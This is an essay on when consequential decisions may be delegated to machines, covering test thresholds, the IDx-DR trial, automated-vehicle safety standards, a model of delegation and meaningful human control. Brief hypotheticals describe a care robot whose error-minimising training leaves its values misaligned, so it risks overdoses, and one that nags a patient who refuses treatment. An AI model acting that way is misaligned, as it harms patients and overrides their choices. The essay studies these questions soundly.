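# When a machine may make consequential decisions, and whether the criteria can be tested

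## Delegated decisions and the path from a moral criterion to a test

Delegating a decision to a machine means giving it authority to decide within stated limits, while people keep the power to set those limits and withdraw the authority. A bank delegates when its software approves a small loan without a clerk's review, as does a hospital when a pump adjusts a patient's insulin overnight. Researchers in machine ethics, the branch of AI ethics that studies how machines can themselves behave ethically, have proposed several moral conditions for delegation. Engineers, and the regulators who admit the machines to the market, need more definite statements about a machine, which a test can show to be false. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that researchers had studied both the ethics of autonomous systems and their technical implementation in some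 detail, but had paid less attention to where the two meet.

One example of a machine that makes decisions is a robot arm that shares a workbench with a person. It fetches parts, holds them while the worker fastens them, and chooses its own path and speed as the worker moves. Another is a care robot that reminds a patient at home to take her medicine. It chooses when to speak, whether to repeat a reminder she has ignored, and whether to tell a nurse about a missed dose.

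Neither fits the older ways of keeping machines harmless. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a research seminar held in May 2016, describes two. In one, operators kept machines such as automated trains and factory arms in strictly controlled environments. In the other, designers gave machines such as robotic floor cleaners very little power to act on their surroundings. The arm at the workbench is not in a strictly controlled environment, because the worker stands within its reach. The care robot, like the floor cleaner, can hardly hurt anyone physically, but what it says can affect whether a sick person takes a drug, and limiting its physical power doesn't prevent that.

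### What the machine takes over

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation broadly, as any function that a device performs independently and that a human used to perform. The definition includes both smoke detectors and autopilots, without distinguishing between them.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the care robot, a sensor in the pillbox registers whether the lid has opened, and software infers from this that the patient has probably missed a dose. A person or the software must then decide whether to remind her, call the nurse or wait. If the decision is to remind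 her, the robot speaks. Delegating the decision means giving the machine authority over that selection. If a clinic automated the sensing and the inference but left the choice to a nurse, the machine would only be advising, and the clinic would not have delegated the decision.

The scale for selection has ten levels and is adapted from one that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level one the computer offers no help. At level two it lists options, at level three it narrows them, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At higher levels it acts first and informs the person afterwards, or only on request. At level ten it ignores the person altogether.

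An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a human approving each one. On the scale, the boundary falls between levels five and six, where the machine begins to act unless a human objects. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a nurse who approves two hundred suggestions a day without reading them is choosing about as much as one who lets the time to object run out. Autonomous systems in this sense can still involve people. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues prefer the phrase "supervised autonomy" for most real systems, in which the machine makes the low-level decisions and a human monitors it and intervenes if necessary. The arm and the care robot both work this way.

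Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. The worker at the bench no longer fetches parts, but must now watch a moving arm. Any claim that the delegation made the bench safer has to account for this new job as well as the arm.

### What makes a decision consequential

Most delegated decisions do not matter much. A consequential decision is one that can seriously affect someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood, especially when it is hard to reverse. Four features make a decision more consequential.

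The most obvious factor is severity. A path that brushes the worker's sleeve does less harm than one that traps a finger against the vice. Reversibility can matter as much. If the care robot speaks an hour too early, it can correct itself, but a patient who takes a second dose of a blood thinner because of a mistaken reminder cannot undo it. The number of people affected is easy to underestimate with software, because ten thousand copies of the same program will make the same mistake in ten thousand homes, perhaps on the same morning. Consent changes what a risk means morally, without making it any smaller. The patient may have agreed to reminders but not to the robot reporting on her to her daughter. The worker has agreed to the job, though how freely depends on what other jobs there are.

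These features do not add up to a score, and reasonable people will weigh them differently, so legislators have tended to draw the line by subject matter. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to automated technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas that count: jobs, schooling, housing, loans and other financial services, medical care, insurance, and essential government services. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It replaces the state's earlier AI Act and will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

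The legal notion is wider than the moral one in that it can cover a machine that only advises, if the advice carries enough weight. It is also narrower, because the list concerns people's access to jobs, homes, credit and the like. A robot arm's choice of path therefore appears to fall outside it, even when the path could sever someone's finger. The list loses part of the moral idea but is easier to apply, since anyone can check whether a decision is about a mortgage, while deciding whether it is "serious" almost always takes an argument. The same trade-off recurs wherever a moral condition has to become a test.

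### Two questions about one machine

A safety engineer assessing the arm lists the ways it could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how bad each one is, and changes the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. The question in machine ethics is which decisions the machine may make in the first place, and what it would need to be like to make them.

The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the field's best-known classification. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. Examples include cash machines that dispense the right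 amount and ground-proximity warning systems in aircraft. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what it should do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will; normal adult humans are the standard example.

The arm is an ethical impact agent simply because it can bruise someone, and its built-in speed limit also makes it an implicit one. The care robot would be an explicit agent if it weighed a patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose, but an implicit one if it followed a fixed instruction to remind her twice and then call the nurse. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.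 *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that the "weaker" ethical agents in the lower part of the scheme are not agents at all. Whether the machine is called an agent matters little for delegation, since a patient who takes a double dose is no better off if the thing that prompted her was not an agent. The objection does have some force on the question of blame. Moor himself would hold a robot only causally responsible and repair it when it goes wrong, which leaves moral responsibility with people or with nobody.

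Some critics doubt that machine ethics has a separate subject. They argue that the "ethical" robots demonstrated in laboratories only extend the range of safe behaviour and should be called "safety plus". Winfield and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which a child absorbed in her phone is about to walk into a hole in the pavement, and you stop her. Stopping her keeps her safe, but it is also a moral act because of the intention behind it. They grant that robots have no intentions, but argue that the designers do, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. They seem more confident in this argument than it merits. If the ethical part lies in the designers' intentions, an ethical robot and a very safe one may behave identically, and a test of behaviour could not distinguish them.

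A better reason for keeping the questions apart is that they can have opposite answers. Suppose the patient understands her illness and refuses her tablets. A robot that nagged her until she gave in would lower the medical risk, and an engineer who considered only that risk would have to call it an improvement. The engineer would take her refusal into account only if someone had already decided, on moral grounds, that it counts. Moor makes a similar point about dinner. A robot may be competent to choose what a woman should eat, but she would still, with good reason, want to choose for herself. The argument can also favour using a machine. Moor thinks the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was dangerously incompetent, and in a disaster like that a robot might distribute help more capably and with less bias.

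This debate has produced four criteria, which are moral conditions that must hold before people may delegate a decision to a machine. The first is that the machine must decide at least as well as a competent person would. The second is that a human must stay in control of the machine and answerable for what it does, which philosophers call meaningful human control. The third is that certain decisions must stay with people, however well a machine could make them. The fourth is that the machine must itself have moral competence, so that it recognises what matters morally in a situation and responds to it. A regulator could demand any one of these criteria or all four.

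### From the criterion to the evidence

Nobody can test a moral criterion as it stands. Charisi and colleagues write that people can manage with prescriptions of good behaviour, but machines need algorithms. Getting from a moral criterion to a test report takes several steps, and somebody makes a choice at each one. The following example uses invented figures to show these steps for the simplest criterion.

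| Step | What it is | The arm at the workbench |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A moral condition on delegating | The robot must not injure the worker |
| Requirement | A claim about the system that could turn out false | If the arm strikes the worker's hand, the force stays below the level that causes injury |
| Measure | The quantity that the tester reads off | Peak force on the hand, in newtons |
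| Threshold | The value that separates a pass from a fail | 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram sack |
| Test procedure | The steps that produce a reading | Drive the arm at full working speed into a sensor as soft as a hand, fifty times, from the least favourable positions |
| Evidence | What the procedure yields | Fifty readings, the highest 82 newtons, with a record of the set-up |

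A requirement becomes testable once it has a measure, a threshold and a procedure that can show it to be false. This requirement has all three, and the arm passes. The inspector then knows that fifty blows to a sensor stayed under 100 newtons, but the criterion was about injury to a worker.

The engineer could have derived a different requirement from the same criterion, such as that the arm must halt before it touches anyone. That requirement would have had to specify the kind of stop, because cutting the power and braking under power have different effects. The criterion does not determine which of the two requirements to choose, although an arm could easily satisfy one and fail the other.

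A moral criterion can fail to yield a test because it has no agreed measure, and without one there is no point in debating a threshold. "Injure" is fairly easy to measure, since a committee can settle disputes such as whether a bruise counts. "The care robot must respect the patient's refusal" is much harder. A tester could count the reminders that follow a refusal, but patients will differ on whether a second reminder is nagging or kindness. Expert opinion does not settle it either. Winfield and colleagues report that when five ethicists judged a machine's decisions in several areas, they disagreed most about whether a health worker or robot should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change her mind.

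Even an agreed measure can miss part of the criterion. Peak force doesn't distinguish a padded cover from the tip of a screwdriver, though at eighty newtons the cover will do little to a hand and the screwdriver will pierce it. It also leaves out the worker who flinches and hits her head on a shelf, and the strained shoulder of someone who has kept up with the arm's pace for six months. Engineers can narrow the gap by adding pressure and separate limits for each part of the body, but Charisi and colleagues doubt that it ever closes, at least for general ethical terms. A machine can implement such a term only in a reduced form, tied to one clear interpretation, because nobody can consider every interpretation a context might require. The sensors reduce it further. The care robot's program may contain the proposition "the patient has taken her dose" when the hardware has detected only an open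 lid.

The remaining break occurs when the measure is sound but no feasible test can show that the threshold is met. Suppose a regulator wants fewer than one serious injury in a million hours of work beside the arm, and will accept only trials as evidence. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For the tester to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, that probability must be at most 0.05 when λ is one in a million, which requires about 3 million hours without a serious injury. One arm running day and night would take about 340 years. A thousand arms could do it in about four months, but only if nobody changed the software during the trial and workers agreed to stand beside arms that had not yet been shown to be safe.

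That example assumes the regulator already has a threshold. Fisher and colleagues note that an autopilot counts as safe if it operates without an accident in a "very high" number of cases, but that how safe is safe enough was still an open question for machines facing moral decisions. More trials would bring the arm's evidence closer to a threshold once someone had set one, but they would not help with the care robot and the refused tablets, because the testers do not yet know what to count.

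## Deciding at least as well as a person would

Under the outcome criterion, people may delegate a decision when they can expect a better result from the machine than from whoever would otherwise decide. The argument for this criterion starts from the harm that refusing to delegate can do. Each year, more than 24,000 people in the United States lose some or all of their vision to diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues noted in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). If a machine could find the disease during a routine visit to the family doctor, a health service that kept the decision with specialists on principle would have to justify leaving some of those patients to lose their sight.

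People already reason this way about each other. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clients who leave their investments to an adviser. His interests differ somewhat from theirs, because he charges fees they would rather not pay, but his greater knowledge makes him worth hiring.

### Accuracy, values and reach

Herrmann and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade. A principal (the person with a decision to make) chooses whether to hand it to an agent (the machine). The result depends on the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its value alignment (how closely its aims match hers) and its reach (which problems and options are open to it). She is unsure about all three, so she uses her own beliefs to compare the expected results of delegating and of deciding herself.

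We first consider accuracy alone, assuming that the agent wants what the person wants and faces the same problems. The model's smallest example has two possible states of the world. If the agent is the care robot, these can be that the patient has taken her dose or that she has missed it. A carer who is out of the house gives each state a probability of 0.5. Silence is worth 1 if the patient has taken the dose and −1 if she has missed it, while a reminder is worth −1 if she has taken it and 1 if she has missed it. Given the carer's beliefs, each option has an expected value of 0. For silence, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1). The robot has a sensor in the pillbox, so its beliefs are more accurate, though it is never certain.

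| True state | Robot's probability that she took it | Value of silence, on the robot's beliefs | Value of a reminder, on the robot's beliefs | Robot's choice | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose taken | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Silence | 1 |
| Dose missed | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Reminder | 1 |

The robot chooses correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 to the carer, while deciding herself is worth 0.

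She might hand over this decision without being willing to hand over every decision. For that, even with shared values, she needs what the model calls total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t as well:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E the agent's. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal prefers the agent's choice, or is at least indifferent, in every possible decision problem if and only if she totally trusts it. The robot meets the condition in the tiny world of the example. In a real house "every quantity" would include the right dose and the odds that a chest pain is serious, and a good pillbox sensor is no reason to defer to a machine about those.

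The requirement is much stricter when the agent's values can differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues proved that a principal who would delegate every problem must agree with the agent's preferences between acts, once she has learnt exactly what it believes and wants. If they disagree about even one pair of acts, and the range of possible acts is rich enough, then in some decision problem the agent will pick the act she likes less. Greater accuracy on other problems can't compensate, because the condition applies to each problem separately.

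A principal who delegates only one kind of problem may never face the troublesome cases. In another of the paper's examples, the principal thinks rain is as likely as not. Someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't, but she does not yet know x. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 0.6 or 0.4. She considers it absurdly underconfident, because she believes that rain is certain when it says 0.6 and impossible when it says 0.4. If x turns out to be 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by taking the bet herself. She expects the agent to take it only when it will rain, winning 0.5 half the time, so delegating is worth 0.25 to her. If x is 0.9, the agent refuses the bet even when its forecast is 0.6, though she would accept if she knew that forecast. Delegating still loses her nothing, because without the forecast she would have refused too. Whatever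 x is, delegating leaves her no worse off by her own beliefs, even though she and the agent disagree about some bets.

She can relax the condition further by averaging over the problems she is likely to meet. A machine with somewhat different aims is then worth using if its mistakes would do her less harm in total than her own, which is how the adviser's client reasons. The answer can also depend on which options are available to each of them. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values and open a box only if its average content is not negative. Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has those three and two more that contain only gains. If every box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so she should let him choose even though he is no wiser than she is. Extra options can also be harmful, since a care robot that can order drugs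 has more ways both to help and to poison someone than one that can only speak.

The model assumes that both parties have coherent beliefs and maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, least of all for neural networks, but defend the assumption as a benchmark. A bigger difficulty for a regulator is that the model takes as given which problems will arise and how bad each mistake would be. It also assumes a single principal who receives all the gains and suffers all the losses, which is not true of a hospital that buys a care robot.

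### Counting errors and weighing them

The harm done by each error is easy to leave out because an error rate looks like a complete answer. Suppose that in 100 decisions a person makes 4 errors that each do 1 unit of harm, and a machine makes 2 errors that each do 3 units. The machine makes half as many errors but does 50 per cent more harm, 6 units compared with the person's 4. It would do less harm than the person only if its two errors averaged less than 2 units each.

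The numbers are invented, but a machine could easily be in this position. The carer's four errors might be unnecessary phone calls, and the robot's two might be reminders to take a blood thinner that the patient has already swallowed. If designers train the robot to make as few errors as possible, it will treat a nuisance and an overdose as equally bad. In the model's terms, the robot's values are misaligned, even though nobody intended harm. The robot would still meet a requirement to make fewer errors than a nurse.

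An engineer can fix the requirement by giving each kind of error a weight and limiting the weighted total. Somebody must then decide how many wasted phone calls are as bad as one overdose. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of error avoids stating that ratio, although the choice of thresholds implies one.

### Thresholds fixed in advance: the IDx-DR trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used separate thresholds for IDx-DR, which it authorised in April 2018. IDx-DR was the first system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The software makes a narrow decision, using photographs of both eyes to report whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy and so needs to see a specialist.

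For the trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten American primary-care practices between January and July 2017. Ordinary staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. An outside company locked the software before the trial began and kept the maker away from the system and the results. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's output.

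Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. The investigators set the figures for both in advance, after discussion with the FDA.

| Measure | Rate the trial had to rule out | Required result | Achieved result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
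| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

IDx-DR passed on both. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker than "passed" suggests, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8 per cent. The trial makes a true sensitivity of 75 per cent very unlikely, but one slightly below 85 per cent is still quite possible. The maker also paid for the trial, although locking the software and withholding the results removed much of the concern about bias.

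Among the 819 people whose results the investigators could fully analyse, the system missed 25 of the 198 who had the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. Sensitivity counts the 25 misses equally, and error rates in general leave out how much harm each mistake could do. Here that information favours the machine, because the missed cases were mostly less urgent. The system detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

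The trial compared the machine with the 85 per cent threshold rather than with doctors, so it did not directly measure whether the machine decides at least as well as a person. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining the eye directly, found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases on the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, and their results varied so much that a machine with a sensitivity of 60 per cent would have done better than the doctors in two of them and worse in the third. The system also cleared six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it checks only for retinopathy. The investigators estimated that about two of the six might have had glaucoma, but cautioned that these were observations only.

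Regulators have since allowed more such systems. The FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and IDx-DR carries the European CE mark as a medium-risk medical device, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. In August 2026, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues published three pivotal studies of another system, AEYE-DS, covering more than 1,200 patients, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The task delegated to these systems has stayed narrow. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the "autonomous" programs as sorting patients for referral, with final diagnosis left to specialists. Another review, *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, cites a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79 to 91 per cent depending on the grading standard,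 so the same software could pass an 85 per cent threshold under one standard and fail it under another.

### The balance of risks on the road

Legislators have compared automated vehicles with human drivers, because driving has no equivalent of a medical reading centre to supply the right answer. The German transport minister's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reported in June 2017 that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks". The commission accepted that some accidents engineers cannot prevent would still happen, provided the balance is clearly positive.

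A positive balance permits delegation but does not require it. The Commission wrote that introducing automated driving "may be" socially and ethically mandated where it can reduce harm, but said that general safety gains alone could not justify forcing people to use it. A summary published by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, strengthened "may be" mandated to "an ethical imperative".

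The rule also does not specify which standard of human driving it means. *Methode zur Bewertung der Risikobilanz autonomer Fahrzeuge aus Kundensicht* (Potdevin and Nowotka, 2021) turns the risk balance into system tests for vehicle owners and licensing bodies, and uses average human performance as the standard. Germany passed a law in 2021 and an ordinance in 2022 for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision under defined conditions. According to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, such vehicles may operate in areas that the authorities have approved individually. The nexus Institut (2026) judged that, despite many pilot projects, the technology was not yet ready for the wider market.

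UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement, which they have not yet done. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, consultation ran until 9 September and the statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

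On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation uses the same comparison, requiring these systems to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

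### Which human is the baseline

Before the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three baselines: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who answered wanted machines to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed.

The choice of human baseline can reverse the verdict on a machine. Suppose careful drivers injure 2 people per million miles, drivers as a whole injure 4, and an automated car injures 3. If the car replaces a cross-section of drivers, it prevents one injury in four, and a regulator who requires it to match careful drivers gives up that benefit. If it mainly replaces careful professionals, it raises injuries on those journeys by half. Under the outcome criterion, the baseline is therefore whatever the machine would replace, which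 for many patients examined with IDx-DR was realistically no examination at all.

Under that answer, a health authority that lets its eye clinics deteriorate makes a mediocre machine look better each year, even if nobody improves the machine. Defenders of the criterion can reply that the authority should compare the machine with the best service it could run for the same money. I would put more weight on this comparison for lasting decisions, because a closed clinic is hard to reopen. But nobody can observe a service that does not exist, and estimates of its results will vary.

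The British Act's second aim guards against a different failure, in which each mile becomes safer but total injuries rise because people travel more. Suppose people drive 100 million miles with 4 injuries per million, or 400 injuries in all. If self-driving cars take over the driving with 3 injuries per million, but their convenience increases travel to 150 million miles, injuries rise to 450.

The Department for Transport prefers the careful and competent driver to the average one as a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The law already holds human drivers to that standard, as the Department's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out. But nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. The best figures available come from the American operator Waymo, whose researchers reported 85 per cent fewer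 serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. The Department rightly reads them as evidence only that one company's cars outperform the average driver in the United States.

The draft principles therefore set no numerical standard. The Department expects that automated cars will not drive enough miles in Britain for a statistically sound comparison in the near future, and crash records become available only after the minister has to decide. It proposes instead to test how the car behaves, such as whether it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adapts to the weather. An examiner can fail a car for passing too close to a cyclist. But the Act is about how many people get hurt, and the Department is assuming that cars that behave well in the test will also be safe on the road. Annual monitoring of the authorised vehicles could later show whether they are.

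### Who bears the new errors

A machine usually removes some of the errors that people made and introduces others, which may harm different people. In a hypothetical city, 100 people a year die in traffic, 70 of them in cars and 30 on foot. After driving is automated, 20 die in cars and 40 on foot. The balance of risks is strongly positive, with 40 fewer deaths a year, but ten more pedestrians die so that people in cars, who at least chose to ride, can be safer.

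The simplest reply is that every other policy does this too, and that refusing the cars would kill 40 more people than accepting them. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply treats the city as one person accepting a small loss for a larger gain, like the single principal in the model of delegation. Here, different people bear the loss and receive the gain.

The German commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but allowed that programming cars to minimise the number of casualties could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Even those people had reason to want the programme, because it lowered their own risk too. The commission still classed a death caused by an automated vehicle as a wrong, even where the manufacturer had taken every reasonable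 precaution and was not liable. So a regulator can be right to license the cars without regarding the deaths they cause as acceptable.

This defence fails for the pedestrians in the imagined city, because their risk went up. Even if the average risk to pedestrians fell, it could still rise for children or wheelchair users if the cars are worse at seeing them. The British draft is looser than the German condition. It says vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group, which appears to allow a proportionate one. The accompanying text is stricter and rejects improving overall safety at the expense of any group's safety.

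To address this objection, a regulator can set a limit for each group as well as for the total. The imagined cars would then fail until their makers had dealt with the pedestrian deaths, and the city would go without the cars' other benefits until then. Separate limits also need far more data, because each group supplies only part of it. The IDx-DR investigators found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 people they analysed were Asian, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

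## Keeping a human in control and answerable

An automated car that injures fewer people than human drivers do will still injure someone, and that person may want somebody to explain what happened, apologise or face punishment. After a crash caused by a careless driver, someone usually owes the victim these things. The criterion of meaningful human control allows people to delegate a decision only if they keep enough control over the machine to be morally responsible for what it does.

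### The responsibility gap

Suppose the care robot learns from experience when its patient is most likely to respond. It moves one reminder to later in the evening, and she takes a second dose of her blood thinner. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the choice. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. By this reasoning, no person would be responsible for the patient's second dose.

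1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The designers could not have foreseen the new timing, because the robot learned it in the patient's home.
3. The nurse and the clinic did not choose the timing and had no way of knowing about it.
4. The robot cannot be responsible, because it does not understand blame and punishment means nothing to it.
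5. So nobody is responsible for the overdose.

According to Veluwenkamp's (2022) summary, Sparrow considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and found that none of them could suitably be held responsible. He also held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such machines. The argument rules out the care robot only if medicine has a similar requirement. It seems not to, since hospitals go on prescribing drugs even though patients sometimes die of reactions that no doctor could have predicted.

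The claim about the designers is the easiest to dispute. They could not have predicted this particular reminder, but they knew they were releasing a machine that would change its own timing. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. On this view, people take on responsibility when they put the robot to work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a version of this view that they call strict moral answerability. Under it, a person who had an earlier chance to take precautions owes an account of the harm, whether or not they were at fault. The patient would then be entitled to an explanation, though not necessarily to see anyone punished.

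Two other philosophers, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, proposed in 2015 that all users of self-driving cars share responsibility for crashes, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. A fund raised this way could pay the patient's hospital bill, but no contributor would have to answer for the reminder.

Veluwenkamp lists Simpson and Müller (2016) and Tigard (2020) among those who deny that there is any gap. One argument for their view is that the overdose was an accident if the designers took reasonable precautions, and the result of negligence if they did not. This works well for a bridge or a drug, because engineers and doctors have long experience of what counts as reasonable. But nobody has yet settled how much precaution is enough for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold.

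John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. In a 2022 paper on tragic choices, he considered decisions in which every option involves a serious moral loss, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, even if the choice was defensible, and letting a machine choose could spare people some of that guilt. This argument doesn't cover the overdose, because the robot had a harmless option. It could also be misused, since a hospital that bought too few ventilators would have a motive to call the result a tragedy and let a machine choose.

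Veluwenkamp separates two worries that discussions of the responsibility gap often confuse. The first is that nobody is responsible. The second is that someone is responsible but can't be identified, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the software or no one can explain what it learned. Good records help with the second worry regardless of how philosophers settle the first. He adds that meaningful human control would matter even if there were no gaps, because the right person should have it.

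### Blame without control

A manager can easily close a responsibility gap on paper by naming someone. Suppose a factory has the worker at the bench sign a form making her the robot arm's supervisor. The arm then swings into a colleague in 0.3 seconds, but she needs 0.7 seconds to react. The company has a responsible person, but she could not have prevented the injury.

When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame even if they had little control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes,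 but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Courts may resist this kind of blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some legal liability requires only a causal connection to the harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A law that assigned criminal blame to a supervisor who lacked these would be unfair and hard to enforce.

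Putting a human "in the loop", with some part in the machine's operation, is not enough to keep her in control and answerable. She may be able to influence some parts of the process but not the ones that matter morally. She may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even if her actions affect the outcome, she may misunderstand what the machine can do. Whether people in this position intervene correctly and in time is a separate, empirical question.

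### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of control on a theory of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. On this view, a person can remain responsible for a decision she hands to a machine, because the machine can be one of the causes that connect her to the outcome. If responsibility required a special human power to act outside the chain of causes, handing over the decision would end her responsibility.

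Fischer and Ravizza say that a person is responsible for an action when she has "guidance control" over it, which has two parts. First, the process that produces the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A severe fear of open spaces may prevent this, as when someone sees that he ought to help a person lying in the street but is unable to go out. Second, the process must be her own, meaning she accepts that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly judge her for them. Brainwashing removes this ownership even if the victim still reasons well.

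Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act. They turn each of the two parts of guidance control into a condition that the whole system of people and machines must meet.

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick, who used it to explain knowledge. A system tracks a fact P when two things hold:

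- if P were true, the system would represent it as true;
- if P were false, the system would not represent it as true.

A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs performed well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The care robot's pillbox sensor has the same weakness. It detects only an open lid, so it would look perfect in a trial where every patient who opened the box also swallowed her tablet.

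The system must also track reasons. If the doctor stops the drug, the reminders should stop too. A tester can check this by changing one morally relevant fact, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as it should. She can then change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the pillbox, and check that the behaviour stays the same. But she can't test every fact, and someone has to decide how responsive the system must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this depends on the setting, and that a healthcare robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

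Engineers can sometimes satisfy the condition without improving the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Similarly, a factory could keep the arm from reaching the height of the worker's head.

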